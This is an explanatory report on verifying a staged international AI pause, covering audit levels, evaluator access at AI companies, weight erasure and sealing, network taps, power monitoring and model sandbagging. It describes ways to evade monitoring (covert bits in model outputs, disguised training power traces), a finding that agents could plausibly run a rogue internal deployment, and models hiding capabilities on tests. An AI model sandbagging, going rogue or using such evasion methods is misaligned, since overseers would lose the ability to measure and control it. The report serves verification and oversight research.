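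Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while answering a question. Auditors can search them for signs that the model has detected a test or computed an answer it doesn't output. If auditors have the weights, they can test the model unobserved on their own machines and compute a fingerprint of the weights file. They can later compare that fingerprint with one taken from the model running in A's data centre, or from the file that A deletes in stage 4.

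Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small set of examples. Researchers have used it in experiments to bring out abilities that models hid on ordinary tests, so permission to fine-tune is probably the most useful one for auditing a declared model. But auditors who fine-tune a model to see how dangerous it can become may create a forbidden model themselves, so they would have to work at a guarded site and destroy the fine-tuned model afterward.

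All these tests cover only models on the list. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "portfolio blindness" for the common mistake of clearing a developer's best-known model while missing a riskier one among its many checkpoints, internal research models and versions for particular customers. Training records show which checkpoints once existed, so auditors can ask what happened to each. Only people are likely to reveal that somebody took a copy away. A message asking where to store the last checkpoint, for example, would be better evidence of kept weights than any test of the declared model.

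Auditors can also read a developer's own safety documents, but then the developer has chosen the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI models, has done several such reviews for Anthropic. METR (2026) worked from an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. For a later review of another Anthropic report, METR also used a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version. Reviewers in this position can find flaws in the developer's argument, but they would struggle to notice a model that the developer never mentions.

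METR learned more when it could use the models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR's staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to information about how the companies used them. They concluded that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that would run inside these companies without human knowledge.

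Deep access is less useful if auditors have little time to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another safety nonprofit then investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' outputs were often wrong or overconfident. Auditors of A would have to read the training records of several companies, probably with similar help.

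### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident auditors can be in their conclusions. The costs are rough estimates from their paper.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; \$300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
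| AAL-2, moderate | Months; \$1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of chip use, interviews across departments | Undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The weights of all models, training data, continuous monitoring, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised chips |
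| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs on all infrastructure, short-notice visits, several independent teams, laboratory tests that destroy sample chips | Evasion methods that nobody designing the checks had thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, but still assume that the company isn't deceiving them. The authors recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for leading developers, and it is a sensible way to find carelessness. But its assumption of honesty is wrong for a staged pause, since B wants the audit precisely because A might cheat.

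AAL-3 auditors could find most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the records of chip use are good enough. But Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 partly with cooperation between the United States and China in mind, and describe its findings as "treaty-grade". In January 2026 they judged AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027, and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

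Even AAL-4 wouldn't be enough for A and B, because it is an audit of a company. If A's army runs a kept model in its own building, auditors with complete access to A's companies may never see it. Auditors at AAL-4 might catch a kept copy when someone runs it on monitored chips, but a copy on a drive in a safe leaves nothing in the logs. The paper also proposes bounties for whistleblowers who report theft or unaccounted computing, which may be the best way to find such a drive.

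### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union argued over this kind of access while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

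An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on security policy, treats the episode as a lesson for AI. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The Soviet side also had to weigh the extra visits against the chances for espionage they would create.

Suppose, for illustration, that seismographs left 50 ambiguous tremors a year. If one was a test, inspectors visiting three sites at random would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and visiting seven would raise that to 14 per cent. If five were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 28 per cent with three visits and 55 per cent with seven. The four extra visits roughly double the chance of detection, but inspectors would still miss a single test most of the time. A and B face the same problem if they set a yearly quota of challenge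 inspections, so the quality of the tip-offs matters at least as much as the quota.

### Separating the answer from the secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. Each state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may expose the rival's weaknesses, which the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If one state needs more access than the other can safely give, they can't reach a deal, even if both would rather pause. The conflict is sharpest when a state can't monitor its rival from outside and inspectors have to enter places that mix permitted and forbidden work.

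Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles with biotechnology. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and its factory may hold many trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The article in War on the Rocks places AI data centres between the two. They are large and draw a lot of power, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, scientists, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Auditors who examine how its chips are connected and used could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

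The article proposes a requirement it calls filterability. The monitoring equipment would have to separate the compliance result from everything else, and the inspected party would have to be able to verify what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors' promises to ignore what they are not supposed to see would not be enough. In A's case, B might receive only the statement that no run on a given cluster exceeded the agreed FLOP limit, and A could check that no other information had left the building.

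Even such a narrow answer reveals information if auditors give it repeatedly. A series of reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and B could combine the reports with power data, satellite images and job advertisements. B can also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI, so A has to guess what future systems will be able to infer from the data it hands over today. The article concedes that filterability against a hostile state is still conjecture.

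Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, tested a system for secure evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial used H100 chips with secure enclaves, which conceal a computation's contents from the machine's operator. This was a small practical step, but all three organisations wanted the trial to work, whereas a state could spend years attacking chips in its own buildings.

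### Managed access in a shared data centre

Managed access is an older, lower-tech way to protect secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all, and limit the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present. Limiting the analysis is especially useful because inspectors learn whether the plant has a banned substance without learning its recipes.

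Suppose A has a data centre with 100,000 chips that serves both commercial customers and A's intelligence agency. Managed access works well for counting the chips, because A can cover the screens and cabling while auditors check serial numbers in a random sample of racks.

It works much less well for finding out what the chips are doing. A chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. To tell them apart, auditors need usage logs, network traffic or part of the computation itself, which A wants to cover up. Auditors have no equivalent of the chemist's yes-or-no test, though engineers hope taps on the network cables could supply one.

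A could instead put all its secret work in a sealed section that auditors never enter. Auditors would then have to assume that every chip in that section might be used to break the rules. If A may seal off 5 per cent of its million chips, that adds 50,000 to the 20,000 that the census could have missed. At the earlier rate per chip, 70,000 chips could complete a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in about seven months, compared with two years for the 20,000 alone.

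Auditors could reduce this risk by limiting the connections between the sealed chips, so that A could run models on them but not easily train a large one. A could still run a model it had kept, and the 50,000 chips could run more than 3,800 copies of the trillion-weight model from the earlier example. Managed access can therefore help support a freeze in a shared data centre, but for a rollback the sealed section would have to be tiny or have its own technical monitoring.

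### What companies and governments offer in 2026

No auditor in 2026 has the access that A and B would need, but several arrangements already cover parts of it.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Access during training | Who pays | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary agreement | Internal systems, much as the company's own risk teams have; no model architecture | METR's donors | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |
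| Four assessors at OpenAI | Voluntary agreements | Selected checkpoints, data and records | Mixed: donors support METR, while Goodfire is a commercial firm | Reports allowed, with redactions and limits on using staff conversations |
| Auditors under the White House accord | None | Apparently for each company to settle | Apparently for each company to settle | Apparently for each company to settle |
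| US and UK state evaluators | Voluntary agreements | Early access to some systems | Taxpayers | The agencies publish selected findings |
| China's regulators | Binding on services offered to the public | Can demand information on training data and algorithms; no routine presence during training | The state | The regulator lists approved services but does not usually publish test results |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives outside evaluators the most access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems in October 2026. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' internal design (their architecture) remain off limits. Anthropic compares this to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News'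 *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. However, bank inspectors work for the state, and a bank can't choose which agency supervises it.

Most of Anthropic's evaluators will have less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers the company is setting up. In the lowest, evaluators such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio study a narrow question and need permission to publish. Even METR's access excludes model architecture, which would matter in a pause because a new design may let a developer get more capability from the same number of FLOP.

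In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

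Critics say these terms fall well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

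The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In a stage audit this would be the most serious gap. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But it may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. B's auditors would need at least those rights, because B must know where they couldn't look before it can be reassured by a clean report.

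The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds little to these voluntary terms so far. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI is quoted saying that its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. If assessments this narrow count, a company can satisfy the accord without letting auditors search for hidden models.

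State evaluators have more authority in principle, but the American and British ones also depend on consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the two governments' testing bodies as voluntary. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and later found two vulnerabilities in it, which it combined into an attack that succeeded about half the time. The European Union's AI Act is stronger on paper because it lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself and demand access to them, including source code.

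In China, rules in force since August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can also require them to explain their training data and algorithms. The rules don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, including secret ones.

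In all these arrangements the auditors answer to the audited company or to its own government. An American test of an American model may reassure Washington, but Beijing has little reason to trust it, and Washington has as little reason to trust a Chinese test of a Chinese model. Each government would therefore need auditors whom the other did not choose. Agreeing on a neutral body would only partly solve this problem, because states usually keep a right to refuse individual inspectors. Iran used that right in 2023 to exclude several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

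Money affects independence too. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and at AAL-3 they would bar the audited company from paying. METR partly meets these conditions. It says on its donation page that it can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of leading AI companies. In August 2026 it reported about \$71 million in commitments over six months. But METR still needs the companies' permission to enter, and an auditor who publishes something embarrassing may not be invited back.

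### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after contacts with outside evaluators. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an external safety researcher. A week before the firings, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with that person to disappear.

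OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute.

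The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it hasn't. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research ran the test and found new weaknesses in the system. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. In November OpenAI included METR among its four assessors. The former employees regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

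Whichever account is right, employees at any AI company now have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. Their caution would most hinder the search for kept weights, which relies heavily on informants. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and A and B could make such interviews compulsory. They could also require a company to tell the auditors whenever it dismisses someone who has spoken to them, and let the auditors interview that person privately.

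## Checking for kept weights and unreported computing

If no informant reports a kept copy, the auditors have to look for it themselves. They can check whether A's declared machines still hold the weights and whether anyone is running a forbidden model.

### Proving that a drive is empty

In stage 4, A starts by deleting the copies it has declared, which may number in the thousands. A company that serves a model on 100,000 chips, with 16 chips to a copy, has more than 6,000 copies in chip memory, plus the copies on the drives that the chips load from. The copies in chip memory disappear when the power goes off. Those on drives stay until somebody overwrites them, and an ordinary delete command usually removes only the file's entry in an index.

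Computer scientists have a stricter method called a proof of secure erasure, which they developed to clear malicious software from cheap connected devices. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes the simplest version, in which the auditor sends the device as much random data as it can store and then asks for it back. Nobody can compress random data, so the device can return all of it only if it has overwritten everything it held before.

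Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replace the full return with spot checks:

1. The auditor sends the random data, and the device stores it.
2. The auditor picks one block at random and asks for its contents.
3. The device answers, and the auditor checks the answer and times it.
4. They repeat this for an agreed number of rounds, and the device passes only if every answer was right and fast enough.

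Suppose A secretly keeps a 1.05-terabyte model on a 16-terabyte drive. The drive then has no room for 6.6 per cent of the random data, so A can answer a single question correctly about 93 per cent of the time. The chance of answering all 100 questions correctly is about one in 900, and for 200 questions it is about one in 800,000.

Without the time limit, the drive could keep the model and fetch the random data from an accomplice. Bursuc and colleagues prove that their protocols are secure if any accomplice is too far away to help in time. That condition is hard to meet in a data centre, because a solid-state drive often takes tens of microseconds to answer, while a fast network can fetch data from another machine's memory in one or two. Auditors would have to unplug the machine from the network before testing its drives.

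The method is also untried at this scale. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three small devices with 138 to 440 kilobytes of memory, and the slow ones took several seconds. A 16-terabyte hard disk holds about 36 million times as much as the largest of these devices. Filling it at 250 megabytes a second would take about 18 hours, although auditors could fill thousands of disks at once.

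Gil-Pons and colleagues also note that this kind of erasure isn't meant to be irreversible. A forensic laboratory may recover traces of old data, and solid-state drives have spare cells that ordinary commands can't reach. If a drive has held forbidden weights, the auditors' best option is to watch it go through a shredder, since drives are cheap compared with AI chips. Secure erasure is more useful for expensive machines that A wants to keep using.

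Whichever method they choose, the auditors learn nothing about copies elsewhere. Searching A's other declared storage for the model's fingerprint wouldn't help much, because the fingerprint changes completely if A alters a single weight, and an encrypted copy looks like random data. A copy would also take up only a millionth of the space in a data centre with an exabyte of storage.

### One slow copy or thousands

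The trillion-weight model in the earlier examples is about the size of Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, which has a stated 1.05 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could hold Mistral Large 4 with about 230 gigabytes to spare for working data. Developers can often compress a model to half a byte per weight with some loss of quality, and seven H100s could hold that version.

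Scher and colleagues describe the numbers in their draft as best guesses that need further study. But lowering the 16-chip allowance wouldn't be enough for a rollback, because a server with enough ordinary memory can run a large model very slowly without any AI chips.

How much harm one slow copy can do depends on the purpose. A few specialists who want help with a biological weapon may need nothing more. A state that wants AI to replace a laboratory's researchers, or to attack many targets at once, needs far more computing. A thousand copies would take about 16,000 H100s, and a site that big is one that auditors have a fair chance of finding unless A disguises it. (The number of copies is only a rough guide to output, since one copy can handle several conversations at once.)

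Monitoring A's chips limits what A can do with a kept copy, but only while A tolerates the monitoring. If A expels the inspectors and loads the copy onto its million declared chips, it could have about 62,000 copies running within days. B would know at once that A had left the pause, but would still need months of retraining. So B has reason to worry about a copy kept on a drive in a safe, even if it is certain A has no hidden chips.

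### Deletion orders and forgotten vials

American authorities have already made companies delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built with its users' photos. In 2022 a federal court order required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had illegally collected from children.

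These orders rely largely on the company's word. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a written statement under penalty of perjury. That is reasonable for a company, because a court can summon its employees and punish it for lying. A sworn statement from A's government would do little for B, because it would be only another declaration, and no court can summon A's officials or punish its government for lying.

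Even an honest statement can be wrong. After the world eradicated smallpox, governments agreed to destroy their samples of the virus or send them to one of two approved laboratories, in the United States and the Soviet Union. In July 2014, government scientists clearing out a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention grew live virus from two of them. For more than 30 years, the United States had unknowingly given a wrong account of where its smallpox was. It had no motive to hide the vials, since it already held one of the two official stocks.

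Weights are easier to lose track of than vials because they don't need a cold room and an engineer's backup can have any file name. A and B should therefore agree in advance on how a party can report a forgotten copy, or the people who find one may keep quiet.

### Sealing the weights instead

A and B could put the weights in sealed storage rather than delete them. Each would encrypt its models, erase the unencrypted copies it had declared, and split the decryption key into shares. If B needed A's consent to unlock its own model, A could cheat and then refuse. Instead, A, B and a neutral state could each hold one share of every key, with any two shares enough to decrypt a model. If auditors caught A with a kept copy, B and the neutral state could then restore B's model within days.

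Sealing doesn't help auditors find kept copies, but it reduces the harm to B if they miss one. It would also let the parties reopen a model together to study it or to test a defence against it. However, sealing shortens the breakout time. Two parties with sealed models could both regain their earlier capabilities a few days after the pause collapsed, whereas the September 2026 proposal set a target of two to three years. The arrangement also depends on the neutral state, because either party could unlock its own models by bribing or threatening that state into handing over its share.

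An inspected state that keeps the sealed material can break the seals, as North Korea did with its spent nuclear fuel. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, about 8,000 fuel rods containing plutonium stayed in North Korea under IAEA seals. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals and expelled the inspectors, and the next year it said it had finished extracting the plutonium. The seals gave other governments immediate warning but no way to stop the extraction. Encrypted weights would be safer in this respect, since A couldn't use the file without a second share of the key.

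It makes sense for A and B to seal their weights first and delete them later, if at all. Deletion lengthens breakout time only if neither has kept a copy, and after stage 3 they still can't verify that.

### Recording what goes in and out

Using a model leaves more evidence than storing its weights, because the chips draw power, prompts go in and answers come out. Auditors can collect this evidence at every declared site, but not at data centres they don't know about.

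In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting network taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap would compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of all data passing through it. B would receive only the hashes, while A would store the data. Later, B's auditors could pick some hashes and require A to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where computers would check whether the data came from permitted work. A couldn't substitute other data, because its hash wouldn't match.

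Passive optical splitters, which contain no processor, give each side a copy of the signal, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A can confirm that only hashes are sent to B, and B can confirm that A has not tampered with them.

A could still try to smuggle results out inside ordinary traffic. The proposed device would therefore overwrite the unused fields in each packet and release packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither could carry a message. The answers themselves are harder to clean. Models choose their words partly at random, and small rounding differences between chips mean that auditors can't always reproduce an answer exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits in each token, the word fragment that models produce one at a time. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to

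$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 4 \times 10^{7} \text{ bits per second,}$$

enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the cluster runs at full capacity and A controls every answer. Developers can also shrink the channel by making their models' calculations exactly repeatable, which DeepSeek has reportedly done in a leading model with little loss of speed.

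Incoming traffic is a larger gap. The design puts no limit on what A could hide there, because customers' prompts and files are too varied. A could bring a kept model into a monitored data centre disguised as customer uploads. The taps would record a hash of it, but the auditors would still have to catch the model when A ran it.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, and the parts to cost much less than the labour. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. They note that other engineers have already built traffic-cleaning hardware that works at the higher speed.

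### Re-running a random sample

Auditors can repeat a random sample of A's computing, though not all of it. For each sampled job, they would run the declared model on the recorded input and compare the result with what A's chips produced. If A had used a kept model but labelled the job as the work of a permitted one, the results would differ.

As with false entries in a declaration, if a fraction $f$ of all jobs are forbidden and auditors check $n$ at random, they pick at least one forbidden job with probability

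$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f$ at 0.1 per cent and $n$ at 3,000, this is about 95 per cent. The total number of jobs doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks work as well for a billion jobs as for a million.

The figure assumes that auditors recognise every forbidden job they check. If they recognise only half, the effective fraction is halved and the probability drops to 78 per cent. If they recognise one in ten, the probability is 26 per cent. Auditors should be good at telling which model A ran, because they can compare the answers. They will be worse at telling whether A used a permitted model for something forbidden, such as research on stronger AI, because that requires judging what the work was for.

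Auditors should also sample by chip time, not by job. A training run that occupies 10,000 chips for a month could appear in A's log as one job among billions, and a sample of jobs would almost never include it.

The table applies the formula to A's million declared chips, with 16 chips to each forbidden copy.

| Forbidden copies running | Share of A's chip time | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks needed if half of them fail to recognise the model |
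|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016% | 187,000 | 374,000 |
| 10 | 0.016% | 18,700 | 37,400 |
| 100 | 0.16% | 1,870 | 3,740 |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 186 | 373 |

A thousand copies would be easy to find. Auditors would probably find even a single copy that ran all year if they made about 500 good checks a day. At the speed that Cankaya and colleagues assume, a 1,000-token answer takes half a second of one chip's time. Even if re-running it took 100 times as long, 500 checks would use only about seven chip-hours a day. Re-running part of a large training run takes much more computing because it may need a cluster of similar size, but few such runs should exist during a freeze.

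A careful cheater would keep the forbidden model off the declared chips or leave its jobs out of the log. To deal with missing jobs, Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting, in which auditors check whether the chip-hours they haven't verified are enough for a violation. If they can account for 97 per cent of A's million chips, the other 30,000 could still run almost 1,900 copies of the Mistral-sized model.

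The main practical difficulty is where to do the re-running. The computers must hold A's weights and its customers' data, so A must be sure that the computers won't leak them, and B must be sure that the computers aren't rigged. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Cankaya and colleagues propose instead that each side use machines it trusts and compare results, with all communication passing through cables that both can watch.

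### Memory checks and power meters

The timed questions used in secure erasure can also show what a working chip has in its memory. If A says that a permitted model takes up 60 of a chip's 80 gigabytes, auditors can fill the other 20 with random data and ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A would then have no room for a second model on that chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) combines such a memory test with timed puzzles that show whether a chip's processors are already busy. The tests need no special security hardware, but they use some of the chip's time and memory, and legitimate work on the same chip can disturb the timings.

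Chips could also record their own activity. In one design from Baker and colleagues, an operator would have to state, whenever it loaded a job, whether the job was training or inference and which parts of memory held the weights. The chip's security features would then support a certificate of what the chip ran. But a tampered chip could leave communications out of its log, and a tampered processor could send the chip unrecorded instructions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical tampering by states among the open problems.

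A power meter avoids this problem because it can sit outside the chip, under the auditors' control. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) describes a test in which a current probe clamped to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 930 five-second traces. A program used these traces to tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. It was less accurate when the operator disguised training as inference.

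In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a program only on permitted work and had it flag anything that looked different. A cheater therefore had to imitate the declared work closely, not just disguise the signs of training. The program caught all 188 episodes in which he had hidden training among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

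Those are strong results for one chip and one very small model, but on a million chips the same false alarm rate would produce more than 110,000 alarms an hour. The method also depends on the initial recordings containing only permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with 340 short recordings of such work. When he added 18 recordings of training, the monitor stopped detecting the best-disguised training run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Auditors would have to supervise the initial recordings and regularly test the monitor with disguised training of their own.

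A single meter for a whole building would be cheaper. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Their method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

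They then tried eight disguises. The most effective was varying the amount of work between pauses, which hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the meter still detected 87 per cent of these runs. The disguise also made learning less efficient. In a small real experiment, the operator needed 93 per cent more computing to get the same result. If that held for large models, a 90-day run would take about 174 days. A could avoid the extra computing by smoothing its power use with large batteries, but auditors would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips. All the power traces in this study were simulated, and Kimpson and colleagues say the next step is to measure a real cluster.

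Power monitoring is much better suited to a freeze than to a rollback. All three studies looked for hidden training, and none tested whether a meter could distinguish a permitted model from a forbidden one when both were answering questions. Auditors would need to make that distinction if A had kept a copy of the forbidden model.

### Do inspectors need any of this?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, question employees, and walk around the data centres. Most AI companies already record what their staff and chips do, so giving inspectors access would mostly mean granting read-only permissions. The essay claims that this could support many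 years of delay while engineers develop something better.

Scher and Thiergart were more doubtful in 2024, writing that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could rely on them against a well-resourced state. Engineers have made some progress since. The hardware firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes what it finds, including failures. Amodo has an interest in promoting this work, and a rack is far smaller than a site with 100,000 chips.

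The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Scher and Thiergart also say that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, and the essay accepts that tools for protecting secrets are not yet robust. They disagree about how much access a state would give its rival, and whether a state would cheat at the sites inspectors visit.

The essay argues that companies would lose little by granting access, because spies can already steal most of their secrets. That may persuade a government that has given up on protecting its laboratories, but it raises a problem for a rollback. If secrets are so easy to steal, spies may already have a developer's weights, and a foreign agency could keep a copy even after the developer honestly deleted all of its own. The argument also covers only commercial secrets, and a government is unlikely to open its military and intelligence systems just because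 its companies are easy to spy on.

The essay's other main assumption is that chip records, satellite images and electricity data would expose any large project outside the inspected companies. This is plausible for a project on the scale of today's leading training runs, but it doesn't hold for one that uses 16 chips and a copied file. The essay cites American and Russian inspectors counting each other's warheads by hand, but those warheads were on deployed missiles. The treaties did not require inspectors to account for all the warheads in storage, which would be the closer equivalent of kept weights.

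A state that can forge chip reports, tamper with hardware and run any code it likes, as the sceptics assume, could probably defeat any one of the methods above. But to stay hidden it would have to defeat all of them every time, as with the layered searches for hidden chips. A monitoring system with a 10 per cent chance of catching a violation each month has a 72 per cent chance of catching it within a year, if the months are independent. If B can tolerate a small violation for a few months, it doesn't need monitoring that is impossible to evade.

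A and B could therefore start stage 1 with inspectors, existing logs and simple power meters, provided each opened its companies to the other. They could install taps and begin re-running samples during stage 2, which would expose the equipment to a year or two of attempted sabotage before stage 3 depended on it. If either side insisted on keeping its secrets, the technology would have to be ready before the pause could start, which would delay it. In stage 4 the dispute hardly matters, because neither the inspectors nor the equipment can find a drive that stays unplugged.

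## Testing whether a model hides what it can do

In stage 3, auditors use test scores to decide which models A and B must restrict, so they need to know whether a low score reflects a model's true ability. A sandbagging model on the permitted list is safer for A than a kept copy, because A can use it openly on monitored chips, whereas auditors have some chance of noticing a kept copy when A runs it.

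### Who does the hiding

Sandbagging can come from the developer or from the model, as Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. A developer can instruct or train a model to do badly, but a model can also underperform without anyone intending it, because of goals or habits it picked up in training. Researchers have seen some models do this in controlled experiments.

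In ordinary safety testing, the developer usually wants to know what its model can do, so the main worry is a model that sandbags on its own. In a staged pause, the developer is being audited and may want the auditors to get the wrong answer. It has the weights, the training data and months to rehearse against any test it expects.

Training a model to do badly also gives a developer much finer control over its score than instructing it to. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5, which normally got 97 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, to answer at a set fraction of its ability. When asked for 60 per cent of its ability, it still got 98 per cent right, and when asked for 20 per cent, it got 1 per cent. With some extra training, a small open model came within about two points of most of the scores they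 requested.

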